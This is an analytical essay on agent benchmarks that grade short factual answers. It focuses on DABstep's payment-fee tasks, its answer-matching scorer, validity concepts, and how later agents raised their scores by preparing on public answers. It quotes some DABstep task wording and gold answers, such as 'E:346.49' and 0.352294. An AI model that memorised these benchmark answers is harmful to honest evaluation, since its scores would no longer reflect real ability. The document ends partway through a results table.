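# Limits of text-only, factoid-graded agent benchmarks: what is lost by excluding visual reasoning and open-ended analysis

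## How an agent benchmark turns a piece of work into a score

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure that turns an agent's work on them into a score. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine, until it returns a result. Companies consult the scores when choosing a model, and researchers cite them as evidence of progress.

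Many of these benchmarks give the agent only text and tables, with no charts, photographs or scanned pages. They also require a factoid answer, meaning a number, a name or a short list. A program compares it with the gold answer, the one answer that the designers count as correct. DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark from the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face, has both restrictions. Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues (2025) write in *DABstep* that these restrictions limit the benchmark's ability to assess visual reasoning, for instance from charts or PDFs, and open-ended analysis such as narratives and recommendations. They call this a deliberate trade-off in favour of objective, scalable evaluation. Whether the trade-off is good depends on what the benchmark leaves out, and most of that is excluded before any agent starts work.

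### The parts of a benchmark

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the task, a single request with defined inputs and a criterion for success. In DABstep, the input files include a table of more than 138,000 card payments, a file of fee rules and a manual that explains how the fees work. The designers also decide which tools the agent may use, which in DABstep means Python. The agent works through the task in steps and submits a final output. A grader scores that output, and the benchmark combines the scores from all tasks into an aggregate score.

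Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. If a travel agent program writes that it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide also points out that a score always reflects both the language model and the harness, the software that feeds the model inputs and runs its tool calls.

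The last step, combining results into a score, also involves a choice. Agents can behave differently from one run to the next, so careful evaluators run each task several times. An agent that succeeds at a task three times in four has an average score of 75%. The chance that it succeeds in all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once in three is about 98%. Which figure matters depends on whether the agent's user can tolerate a failure.

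### What has to go before a program can grade the answer

Suppose a finance manager asks an analyst, "Why did our payment costs rise in March, and what should we do?" The request is ordinary, but no program can grade the reply as it stands.

Some of the trouble is vagueness, which a benchmark designer can fix. "Payment costs" might mean the fees that card networks charge, or those fees plus fraud losses. The rise might be in total euros or in cents per transaction, and it might be measured against February or against the previous March. The designer picks one reading of each and writes it into the question. The designer also freezes the data, because a gold answer computed from live records would soon be out of date.

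The "why" is harder to preserve because the increase may have several causes. Sales may have grown, customers may have shifted towards costlier cards, or fraud may have risen. In DABstep's data, fraud can itself change the fees, since a merchant's monthly fraud rate and monthly volume help determine which fee rules apply. All of these can be true together, and the share of the increase that an analyst assigns to each can depend on the order in which she accounts for them, so there are several defensible answers and no single gold answer. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark they built from interviews with six enterprises. They left out open-ended queries such as "why are my sales going down?" because these have no single stable answer, although they describe such queries as common.

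The benchmark leaves out the recommendation for a similar reason. What the company should do depends on its contracts, how many extra security checks its customers will tolerate, and how much risk the manager will accept. The files contain little of this information, and two competent analysts could reasonably disagree.

The remaining question might be, "By how many euros did the total fees of merchant X in March 2023 exceed those of February 2023? Give a number rounded to two decimals." The agent must still read the manual, find the rules that apply, join several tables and get the arithmetic right. But somebody else has already decided what was worth computing, and the agent doesn't have to weigh explanations or tell the manager anything she can act on. What-if questions can restore a little of the advice, and DABstep has some, such as how a merchant's fees would change if its business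 category changed. An agent that answers one has done the calculation behind a recommendation but hasn't chosen which option to calculate.

The benchmark also changes the input. The analyst would probably have opened a card network's fee handbook, and perhaps a dashboard with a chart of monthly costs. Egg and colleagues note that business rules in finance are often found in extensive handbooks from networks, regulators and processors. For DABstep, they distilled this material into Markdown, a plain-text format. The euro question did not require this step. A fee table in a PDF contains the same number as one in plain text, so the gold answer would have been the same.

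### Two choices that look like one

What the agent may see and what it must return are therefore separate decisions, although DABstep's designers give one justification for both. Their own table of 24 benchmarks is good evidence that the two are separate. Egg and colleagues mark six of the benchmarks as multimodal, meaning that the agent has to handle more than text, and five of those six as open to objective evaluation. The five include GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and OSWorld, which tests them on a whole desktop computer. If anything, the table undercounts multimodal benchmarks, since it lists Spider2-V as not multimodal although the title of the paper that introduced it asks how far "multimodal agents" have come. Wanting an objective grade is a reason to restrict the output, but a designer who also excludes images needs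 another reason, such as cost or a simple set-up.

The two choices give four combinations. DABstep provides text and tables and requires a factoid answer. GAIA also requires a short answer with one accepted value, but its questions can involve images. On the open-ended side, *LitReview Arena* (2026) has experts rank literature reviews written by agents and people. It is roughly text-only, since the experts judge coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness, not figures or page layout. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's collection of economically valuable tasks from real occupations, provides reference files and requires finished deliverables. According to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses the tasks, the material includes documents, spreadsheets, presentations, code and media.

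| | Factoid answer out | Open-ended product out |
|---|---|---|
| **Text and tables in** | DABstep | LitReview Arena |
| **Images, documents and page layouts in** | GAIA | GDPval |

WebArena and OSWorld fit the left-hand column only loosely, because their agents often change a website or file instead of giving a short answer. They still belong there because the column's main criterion is that a program can check the result.

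### Four kinds of grader

Answer matching is the cheapest grading method. A program compares the agent's answer with the gold answer, usually ignoring harmless differences such as capitals or currency signs. Matching that ignores these differences is called quasi-exact match. The rules can be lenient. For example, Ma and colleagues' scripts pass any response that contains the gold answer, even if other statements in it are false.

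Execution tests run what the agent made or inspect what it changed. For a coding task, the grader runs the software's test suite. For a shopping task in WebArena, it checks the site's backend for the order rather than relying on the confirmation page.

When the output is a note, a reply or a report, many designers write a rubric (a list of separately judged criteria) and have a second language model, called a judge model, apply it. *ShellBench* (2026) uses a judge model for 90 of its 100 everyday agent tasks because string checks grade free-form output poorly.

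Human experts can also compare the agent's product with a professional's. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites the Remote Labor Index, in which trained evaluators and subject experts decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's deliverable at least as good as the human one. This method is slow and expensive, but designers still use it as the standard for checking cheaper ways to grade open-ended professional work.

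### Reliability and validity

Educational testing has faced the same choice for decades, between multiple-choice papers and essays, and its vocabulary applies well here. Reliability is the stability of a result. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) illustrates it with a student who takes a test twice and gets nearly the same score. Where people grade by judgment, there is also scorer reliability, the extent to which two graders using the same criteria agree. Validity concerns what the score means. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity applies to how people interpret a score and the actions they base on it, rather than to the test itself.

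A test can be reliable without being valid. BBQ is a multiple-choice benchmark whose accuracy score developers report as a measure of social bias in language models. Graders only check which option the model picked, so they always agree. One item mentions that a woman and a man often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong; the correct choice is that the question has no answer. A model might pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on BBQ accuracy follow rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. The BBQ score is therefore repeatable, but to a considerable degree it measures reasoning instead of bias.

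In Messick's terms, BBQ suffers from construct-irrelevant variance, because something outside the construct (the ability or trait a test is meant to measure) affects its score. The other main threat to validity he identifies is construct underrepresentation, where the test is "too narrow and fails to include important dimensions or facets" of the construct. A text-only benchmark with factoid answers is open to this criticism if people read its score as a measure of competence at data analysis.

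What a test should capture depends on what its score is claimed to measure. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which may be an irrelevant nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of what a test of "mathematical power", as American teachers' standards defined it, should capture. Similarly, a DABstep score leaves out rather little if it is read as a measure of how well agents compute exact answers from payment records and a rulebook, but the same score leaves out the chart, the explanation and the advice if it is read as a measure of how well they would do an analyst's job.

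*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) splits the validity of agent benchmarks into two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target ability, and outcome validity holds when it gets a passing grade if and only if it succeeded at the task. Factoid answers weaken task validity but mostly secure outcome validity, because a match with a correct gold answer is seldom an accident. Automated grading can still lack outcome validity, however. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the solution the test expected.

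A benchmark of open-ended tasks can also underrepresent the field it is meant to measure. The National Research Council observed that essays, experiments and similar assessments take so long that a test can include only a few, which leaves much of the field unsampled. A benchmark made up of a few long reports may therefore cover little of the field, even if each task is realistic.

### How common the narrow format is

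The broadest count is in *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria.

| Scoring method | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft match (one correct answer, partial credit) | 20.9% | 0.9% |
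| Judge model | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Free response was the most common response format, used by 46.4% of the benchmarks. At most 30.1% used judge models or human raters, and that maximum assumes no benchmark used both. So at least 16% let the model write freely but had no person or judge model assess what it wrote. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that their scores measure what they are supposed to.

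The review covers papers only up to 2024, most of its benchmarks test language models rather than agents, and it omits benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. Judge models have probably become more common since then. A benchmark like *ShellBench*, which uses a judge model to grade nine in ten of its tasks, would have been unusual in that sample.

The choice of grader also affects how models rank. Desai and colleagues tested whether sharing a concept, such as reasoning or refusal, or sharing a score format predicts that two benchmarks will rank models alike. Both did, but format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they classified formats only by whether a judge model did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept vanished. Long answers may draw on abilities that short ones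 do not need, in which case factoid benchmarks miss those abilities. Or judge models may have biases that favor the same models whatever the subject. The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the study left out multi-turn tasks, so it does not show whether agents' rankings would shift in the same way.

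## Factoid answers: how DABstep grades them and why its designers chose them

DABstep relies entirely on answer matching. An agent may read the manual and write several programs, discarding some, but the grader receives only its final answer. How much that answer shows about the agent depends on what the questions ask and what the grader accepts as a match.

### The questions and the files

The benchmark has 450 tasks, 72 easy and 378 hard, which Egg and colleagues selected from internal queries at Adyen. An easy task usually needs one table and little background knowledge, as in "Which card scheme had the highest average fraud rate in 2023?" (a card scheme is a payment network like Visa). A hard task combines several files with rules from the manual. One asks how a merchant's fees for 2023 would have differed if the merchant had changed its category code, the number that classifies its line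 of business, before the year began. *Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning (DABStep)* (Egg, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025), the article that launched the benchmark, reproduces part of a 220-line reference solution to this question. The solution adds up the merchant's fees for the year, changes the category code, adds them up again and subtracts.

Every agent gets the same seven files. The two main data files are the payments table and a list of 1,000 fee rules. Three smaller tables cover the merchants, the category codes and the countries of the acquirers, the banks that process payments for merchants. The other two are text files, the manual and a guide to the payments table's columns. The manual is about 22,000 characters long, according to *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026), a study of what helps agents on DABstep.

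A fee rule consists of a price and a set of conditions. The price is a fixed amount plus a rate in ten-thousandths of the payment, so a rule with a fixed amount of €0.10 and a rate of 19 charges €0.10 + 19 × €50 / 10,000 = €0.195 on a €50 payment. The conditions are harder to handle than the arithmetic. They can cover the card scheme, the merchant's account type and category, whether the card is a credit card, and the merchant's fraud rate and volume for the month. A condition with no value matches every value, so an agent that reads it as "unknown" will wrongly drop rules.

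DABstep's tasks are realistic, but according to a footnote in the launch article, the designers generated the data synthetically, invented the merchants' names, volumes and fees, and deliberately raised the fraud rates. The paper, by contrast, calls the payments anonymized. An analyst who pointed out that the fraud rates looked implausible would be right, but DABstep has no way to credit that observation.

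The figure of 450 also overstates the variety of the questions. Egg and colleagues wrote 95 core questions and multiplied them by changing the merchant, the month or a threshold. All 378 hard tasks come from 23 of the core questions, which leaves one core question for each easy task. The designers wanted to make lucky guesses and memorized answers less useful, and to see whether an agent can repeat its reasoning on new values. That aim is sensible, and short answers make it easy to pursue because the reference program can compute a new gold answer for every variant. But each hard core question accounts for about 16 tasks on average, or more than four percentage points of the hard score, so an agent that misreads one rule can get every variant of a question wrong. Ye grouped the tasks differently and found 113 question shapes, 12 of which make up half the benchmark. Of the 332 hard tasks in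 that study, 294 concern fees.

Each question comes with guidance on the form of the answer, such as "Answer must be the name of the scheme." An agent should submit an empty string for an empty list, and "Not Applicable" if the question has no relevant answer. The guidance can contain errors. One sample question in the launch article asks which authorization indicator, a letter code for how a payment was authorized, a merchant should steer customers towards to reduce fraud at the lowest fees. The guidance calls for the indicator and its cost, but its template is "{card_scheme}:{fee}". The sample answer is "E:346.49", where E is an indicator, not a card scheme, so an agent that followed the template literally would get the answer wrong.

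The designers keep the gold answers hidden, except those for a small developer set. Participants upload a file of answers, and an online leaderboard scores it. According to Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, each line must contain the task's identifier and the agent's answer, and the agent's reasoning is optional. Ye reconstructed the answers to 401 tasks from results that the leaderboard publishes, so the answers are only partly secret.

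### Scores at launch

Egg and colleagues tested 16 models in early 2025, giving most of them at most ten steps per task and a generic prompt. Later agents have scored far higher, but these results show how models performed on the benchmark when its designers defended the format.

| Model | Cost of the full run | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | $93 | 76.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $139 | 75.0% | 13.8% |
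| GPT-4.1 | $155 | 80.6% | 12.4% |
| o1 | $435 | 69.4% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | $2 | 66.7% | 5.6% |

The best model on hard tasks, o4-mini, answered 55 of the 378 hard tasks correctly (14.55%) and 55 of the 72 easy ones (76.39%). According to the launch article, people averaged 62% on the easy tasks after more than three hours of work. The article gives no human figure for the hard tasks, so we can't tell from the early scores how far the models were from a competent analyst.

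In one published trace, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to list the fee rules that applied to a merchant called Belles_cookbook_store on the tenth day of 2023. The agent loaded the manual, looked up the merchant, found its 37 payments that day, filtered the fee rules by several conditions and returned 32 rule numbers. It never computed the merchant's monthly fraud rate and volume, which exclude some of those rules, so its list contained every correct rule and some extra ones. DABstep gives this answer zero, the same as a blank. Egg and colleagues diagnosed the mistake by reading the trace, since the score doesn't show which steps were correct or which one was missing.

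### The scoring procedure

The program first converts the submitted answer and the gold answer to lower case and removes surrounding spaces. The next step depends on the type of answer.

If both answers are numbers, the program ignores currency signs and thousands separators and accepts the submission when the two values differ by no more than a small tolerance. If both are lists, it splits them at commas or semicolons, normalizes and sorts the elements, and rejects the submission at once if the lists differ in length. Otherwise it runs the whole procedure again on each pair of elements. (The paper's description makes an exception for tasks that require a particular order, though the pseudocode always sorts.)

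It treats everything else as text. It removes punctuation and extra spaces, then accepts an exact match. If the two strings don't match exactly, it calculates their similarity, for instance from the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and accepts a similarity above 0.95.

The table below applies this procedure to five invented submissions. The three numerical ones answer a question such as "By how many euros did the merchant's fees rise?", which comes with guidance to round to two decimals.

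| Gold answer | Submission | What the program does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234.56 | €1,234.56 | Removes the euro sign and the comma and finds no difference | Right |
| 1234.56 | 1234.6 | Finds a difference of 0.04, which exceeds the tolerance | Wrong |
| 1234.56 | The fees rose by 1,234.56 euros. | Cannot read the sentence as a number, compares it as text and finds little similarity | Wrong |
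| Nike, Uber, Spotify | uber, spotify, nike | Normalizes and sorts both lists and finds three matches | Right |
| 12, 40, 77 | 12, 40, 77, 91 | Finds that the lists differ in length | Wrong |

The sentence contains the right answer and is arguably what a colleague would prefer. But with punctuation removed, it has 29 characters against the gold answer's six, so the similarity is far below 0.95. Egg and colleagues report a "non-trivial amount of errors" from agents that ignored the format guidance, often by writing conversational text where the task called for a number. Ye also found that some losses on easy tasks came from prose the scorer could not parse. A DABstep score therefore measures format compliance as well as analysis, although the designers say they did not mean formatting to be the focus.

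The published procedure also handles answers that combine a label with a number poorly. It treats "E:346.49" as text, with no numerical tolerance, so "E:346.490" would fail although the value is the same. Whether a misspelled name passes depends on the similarity formula, which the paper does not specify. Leaving the last letter off "SwiftCharge", one of the card schemes in the data, gives a similarity of 0.91, which fails, if the program divides the one edit by the length of the longer word. A common alternative divides it by the combined length of both words and gives 0.952, which passes.

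The tolerance matters more. The paper's prose gives 0.0001 as an example, but its pseudocode uses 0.01. One task that Ye examined asked for the average fee that a card scheme called NexPay would charge for a €50 credit transaction. The gold answer was 0.352294. Agents that dropped the rules with no value in the credit field got 0.353053, which is about 0.0008 too high. A tolerance of 0.0001 would reject that answer, but 0.01 would accept it, even though the hard tasks are meant to detect this sort of misreading.

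According to Ye, the code that Adyen released follows yet another rule, rounding both numbers to the precision of the less precise one before comparing them. The badly rounded 1234.6 in the table would therefore pass, because 1234.56 also rounds to 1234.6. The code also accepts "D:219.36" where the gold answer is just "D". The scorer has changed over time, and the history of Adyen's repository includes a later revision titled "fix: evaluation and scorer test". DABstep's designers modelled the evaluation on GAIA, but the GAIA scorer published by Hugging Face is stricter with numbers. It removes symbols such as currency signs and then requires exact equality. Whether an answer is marked right can thus depend on which reasonable set of matching rules the scorer uses.

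To check their scorer, Egg and colleagues collected 75 answers from several models and had two annotators mark each one right or wrong. The annotators agreed on 97.3% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. The scorer matched their final verdict on all 75 (reported confidence interval 96.2% to 100%), which is good evidence that it seldom misjudges an ordinary answer. But the annotators worked from the gold answers and the task instructions, so they had no reason to notice a wrong gold answer, and they may well have failed a correct number in the wrong format, as the scorer does.

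### The argument for short answers

The designers' reasons, which they give in several places, fit together as an argument:

1. Useful data analysis can end in a stated value, such as a fee or the name of a merchant.
2. Given the documents, that value is unique.
3. A program can recognize the value when an agent submits it.
4. The resulting scores are therefore objective, cheap and comparable between agents.

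There are good reasons to grade short factual answers. A merchant asking what a different category code would cost needs a number, and a well-written report with the wrong number is worse than no report. Finding that number may take hours of careful work. Low early scores on the hard tasks showed that a benchmark can be difficult without requiring any prose.

A manager at a payments company might ask, "Which merchant should we reprice first?" The answer is also short, a merchant's name, but it is hard to grade because the name alone would be little help to the manager. She has to justify the new price to the merchant and needs the agent's reasons to do so. In the launch article, Egg and colleagues describe complex analysis as a sequence that ends with "providing recommendations that will steer the direction of the business." DABstep tests much of this sequence but not the final recommendations.

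The repricing question also lacks a unique answer. The company might start with the merchant that earns it the least, the one whose costs have risen fastest, or the one most likely to accept a higher price, and these may be different merchants. A designer could fix the criterion, such as the highest fees as a share of payments in 2023, but then the agent would no longer have to choose it, which is the part that requires judgment.

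### Whether the documents settle the answer

According to the leaderboard page, each question has "only one correct answer". This is plausible for most of DABstep's questions, since they name the merchant, the period and the quantity, but the fee rules leave some room for interpretation. The manual says that a null field, meaning one with no value, applies to all possible values. But Ye points out that list fields in the fee file are never null. Those without values contain an empty list, which the manual never mentions.

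Ye tested how much this matters by reversing the interpretation in a set of database queries that otherwise reproduced the gold answers. The answer changed on 87 of the 97 tasks that require matching payments with fee rules. Ye also found bands that share a boundary value, and the manual's phrase "between A and B" leaves unclear which band that value belongs to.

These gaps do not make the gold answers arbitrary. If an empty list matched nothing, the rules containing one could never apply to a payment, so a careful analyst would probably settle on the intended reading. Ye argues that agents can recover all of these conventions from the data. Still, the documents alone don't make the answer unique, because whoever answers the question must also interpret them sensibly.

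An analyst unsure how to treat the empty lists would ask a colleague, or choose an interpretation and state it in her report. An agent in DABstep has nobody to ask, and it risks failing the format check if it states its assumption in the answer. An agent that notices the ambiguity but guesses wrong gets the same score as one that doesn't notice it.

A program can match the gold answer in all of these cases, so its success on the 75 test answers is not evidence about the ambiguity. The same is true of the repricing question. If the designers had stored "Crossfit Hanna" as the gold answer, the program would have matched it without error, and every agent with a good case for another merchant would have failed.

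### Objective, cheap and comparable

Within these limits, the scores are objective in a useful sense. The same version of the grading code always gives the same answer the same score, and confident prose can't raise it. When the gold answer is right and the question is clear, there is little room to dispute the result.

Factoid answers are also cheap to grade, although most of the expense of an evaluation comes from running the model. Running o1 on the whole benchmark cost $435, or about 97 cents per task, and running DeepSeek V3 cost $2. Matching the answers afterwards costs practically nothing. A judge model could also have marked 450 short answers at modest expense, so the saving is greatest when a benchmark would otherwise require judges to read long reports. Automatic grading can also be used to train agents, which the designers' paper does not discuss. EnvCommons has turned the same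 450 tasks into a training environment that gives an agent a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, without a judge model. Its developers had to reverse-engineer the gold answers and the grader.

Comparability is the weakest of the three claims, because a grading program can remove disagreement between graders, but scores also depend on the prompt and on variation between runs. The launch article reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 0% with the prompt used for the other models. The designers had to write a separate prompt for them, with which o3-mini scored 16%, the best result at the time. The later paper reports 13.76% for o3-mini. Even with a fixed prompt, an agent's answers may vary. Ye compared two nearly identical runs of one agent, set to minimize randomness, and found that the grade changed on 94 of 401 tasks,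 although overall accuracy was similar.

The main alternative the designers considered was a judge model. Egg and colleagues say that judge models are known for biases, make the evaluation subjective, and add cost and infrastructure. In the launch article, they criticize another data-science benchmark, DSBench, for using GPT-4 as its evaluator. These concerns are reasonable, but the designers support them with other people's work and did not test a judge model on DABstep's answers. Their own check compared the grading program only with people. The concerns also apply more to essays than to factoids. A judge model that only had to decide whether "The fees rose by 1,234.56 euros" states the same amount as "1234.56" would have little room for subjective judgment, and it would have accepted the correct sentence in the table above, which the program rejected.

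The paper also justifies excluding images as a way to keep evaluation objective and scalable. But a question that involves an image can still have a short answer that a program can check, as GAIA shows. The designers wanted a simple set-up that needs only a standard Python installation. That might be a better reason to exclude images, but they do not give it as one. Egg and colleagues say that both restrictions, to text and to factoid answers, belong to the first version of the benchmark. They plan to add PDF manuals, tasks with images, other industries, and agents that can ask for clarification, explore data and synthesize what they find. The launch article adds that agents should eventually interpret and create charts. It calls the current tasks "very narrow and limited in scope", mostly fraud and payment fees, and recommends reading DABstep's scores alongside those of other benchmarks.

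### Other benchmarks built on the same reasoning

DABstep's designers selected questions because they had short answers. *InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 257 data-analysis questions, instead adds constraints and format requirements to open questions until a program can check each answer. For example, the question of whether two columns in a table are related has no single answer until somebody specifies the measure of correlation, the significance level and how strong a correlation must be to count. Once the question includes these details, two competent analysts should get the same result.

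The method lets a program grade more kinds of question, but it also makes decisions for the agent that an analyst would normally make. An agent can pass by running the prescribed test correctly even if it would never have chosen that test, or would have chosen a bad one. DABstep leaves a little more for the agent to decide, since many of its rules are in the manual and the agent has to work out which ones apply.

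*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) automates the whole process. Its program picks an entity such as Mount Fuji from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and retrieves a property such as its elevation. It puts the number into a formula, such as one for the air pressure at the summit, and stores the result as the gold answer. A language model then writes the question, which describes the mountain through clues without naming it. The agent has to identify the mountain, look up the elevation and do the calculation.

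Code computes every gold answer, so the method can test only reasoning that someone can write as a deterministic computation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and list open-ended synthesis, argument and causal explanation among the things their benchmark does not test. They present the limit as a design choice and suggest that new templates could extend the benchmark, even to causal inference, provided the inference can be expressed as a computation.

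Some questions were faulty even though their answers were computed. Experts reviewed 354 of the generated questions and judged only 76% valid. Of the 86 faulty ones, 30 relied on wrong or outdated database entries, and 24 had descriptions that were ambiguous or fitted more than one entity. On a sample of 159 questions, two independent reviewers agreed 76% of the time, and their disagreements were mostly about ambiguity and facts that the language model had made up. Reviewers therefore still needed subjective judgment, but to decide whether the questions were valid rather than to grade the answers. DABstep avoids outdated entries by freezing its data, but it has no such protection against ambiguity.

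Lee and colleagues also tracked whether a model identified the right entity, separately from whether its final answer was right. On the valid questions, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model they tested, identified the right entity 86% of the time but gave the right answer only 20% of the time. Most of its failures came from using the wrong value for a property. A reader who saw only the 20% might have concluded that the model was bad at finding the right entity.

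BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions for agents that search the web, has a similar rationale. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI wanted answers that were hard to find and easy to verify, so their question writers started from a fact and worked backwards to an obscure description of it (*BrowseComp*, 2025). They acknowledge that this avoids much of what real users ask for, including long answers and the handling of ambiguous requests. They compare the benchmark to programming competitions, which leave out most of a software engineer's job but are still informative about coding ability. They also acknowledge that a question built backwards may have a second valid answer its writer didn't think of.

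BrowseComp also asks for short answers, but instead of string matching, it uses a language model to judge whether a submission means the same as the reference answer. The answers remain easy to check, and an agent that replies in a full sentence can still be marked correct. Short answers therefore don't require grading without a model, although DABstep's designers present the two together.

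## What high factoid scores show: DABstep since its release

Early scores on DABstep's hard tasks were low, but by March 2026 an agent was answering nine in ten correctly. Some of the rise came from better models and much of it from preparing for these particular questions, so the same score can mean quite different things for different agents.

### From 15% to 90%

Google's DS-STAR reached 45.24% on the hard tasks in September 2025, about three times the best launch score. *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that first writes a script for each data file to print a description of its contents. The agent then plans one step, writes and runs the code, and has a judge model check whether the plan is sufficient to answer the question. If it isn't, the agent either adds a step or discards a faulty step and everything after it, then plans again from there. Most of the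 gain came from the harness, since the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got only 10.05% of the hard tasks right when the same researchers ran it in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls.

*Data Agents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents DataAgent, which scored 50.79% on DABstep. The agent introduced in NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) holds the current record on the validated leaderboard, at 89.95%. According to Adyen and Hugging Face, validation confirms that a team got its results with a novel approach involving data-analysis agents, which is a weaker condition than success on new questions. They have closed validation because a second version of DABstep is coming.

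| Agent | Model that answers the questions | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best launch result on hard tasks | o4-mini | 76.4% | 14.6% |
| DS-STAR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 45.2% |
| DataAgent | Qwen 3 | 94.4% | 50.8% |
| Claude Code, with no preparation | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.2% | 66.9% |
| DataPilot | Qwen 3 | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| NVIDIA's agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.5% | 90.0% |

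### Preparing for the questions

NVIDIA's agent does most of its work before it sees a test question. A large model, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, solves a batch of practice tasks from the developer set, whose answers are public. It checks its results against those answers and rewrites its code until the same functions work for several tasks, which produces a library of tested helper functions. For example, listing the fee rules that apply to a merchant and calculating that merchant's fees for a month begin with the same steps, so one function can serve both.

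A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then answers the benchmark's questions by calling these functions. It has a description of the inputs they take, but not their code. Afterwards a large model reviews the answers to the test questions. It has no gold answers at this stage, but it can look for similar questions that the small model solved in conflicting ways. The large model's findings go into the small model's instructions for later runs.

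NVIDIA compared this agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran on Opus 4.5 and had to solve every task from scratch. Claude Code took ten minutes per task, compared with 20 seconds for NVIDIA's agent. Claude Code scored slightly better on the easy tasks but 23 points worse on the hard ones. NVIDIA's agent did better on hard tasks than on easy ones, probably because the hard tasks are variants of so few core questions. One correct function can solve about 16 of them, while preparation helps less on the easy tasks, which do not repeat.

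Egg and colleagues created these variants to test whether an agent could repeat its reasoning, and a stored function repeats it perfectly. But a person or a larger model did that reasoning earlier, with answers to check it against. Ye points out that nothing in the benchmark forbids this, and it would be a mistake for a payments company not to do the same for a report it runs every month. Still, Claude Code's score of 66.93% is probably a better guide to how a strong agent would handle an unfamiliar payments question.

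MotherDuck, which sells a cloud data warehouse, went further and tuned an agent on the test questions themselves. Its June 2026 post, *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers*, reports a score of 100% on 445 questions. MotherDuck collected the expected answers from public submissions and excluded five questions where the consensus answer conflicted with the data. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, answered the questions with the help of a set of notes. Claude Opus 4.8 compared Gemini's mistakes with the expected answers and rewrote the notes, and MotherDuck repeated this cycle until no mistakes remained. The post states that the aim was to get these questions right, not to generalize to a held-out set.

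One of the corrections concerned the faulty answer template in the questions about steering customers away from fraud, where the accepted answer is a single letter. Gemini followed the template and failed, then passed once its permanent instructions included the right format. It had learned about an error in DABstep, which is knowledge that would be useless in a payments department.

MotherDuck's *Context belongs in the warehouse*, from the following month, reports 418 of 419 held-out questions correct with the same cheap model, which had made 302 errors without the notes. This is weaker evidence that the method generalizes than held-out results normally provide, because a held-out DABstep question may be one that the developers have already seen, with a different merchant or month.

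### An empty field that means everything

Much of what these teams stored explains how to read the fee rules correctly, especially what an empty field means. Three invented rules for one card scheme illustrate this. As before, the fee is a fixed amount plus a rate in ten-thousandths of the payment.

| Rule | Type of card | Fixed amount | Rate | Fee on a €50 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Credit | €0.10 | 20 | €0.20 |
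| B | Debit | €0.05 | 10 | €0.10 |
| C | (empty) | €0.04 | 40 | €0.24 |

Suppose the task is to find the average fee on a €50 credit payment. Rule C has no entry for card type, so it applies to every type, including credit. The average of rules A and C is €0.22. An agent that searches the table for rules marked "credit" finds only rule A and answers €0.20.

The error is larger when the question asks what a merchant paid because, as MotherDuck explains, a payment incurs the fee from every rule that matches it. The correct total here is €0.44, but the agent answers €0.20. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a search for rows where the card type equals "credit" skips rows where the field is empty. The query still returns a plausible number without an error, so nothing warns the agent about the mistake.

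### The same rules, delivered in different ways

Ye tested each of four models on the tasks under four conditions to find out which part of the preparation raises the score. In one condition, the bare schema, an agent could inspect and query the tables but had no documentation. In another, it had the same tools and a prompt of about 24,000 characters that included the full text of DABstep's manual.

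In the condition with documented rules, the agent had a short prompt and nine tools, some of which returned explanations of terms or rules, often with the matching SQL. Ye wrote these entries from the manual and the data guide and froze them before the first run. The condition with empty lookup tools kept the same nine tools and the instruction to use them, but Ye deleted the text of every entry, so an agent that looked up "fees" was told that no documentation was available. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of the knowledge from the effect of having to look things up.

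| Hard tasks answered correctly | GLM 5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare schema | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Empty lookup tools | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
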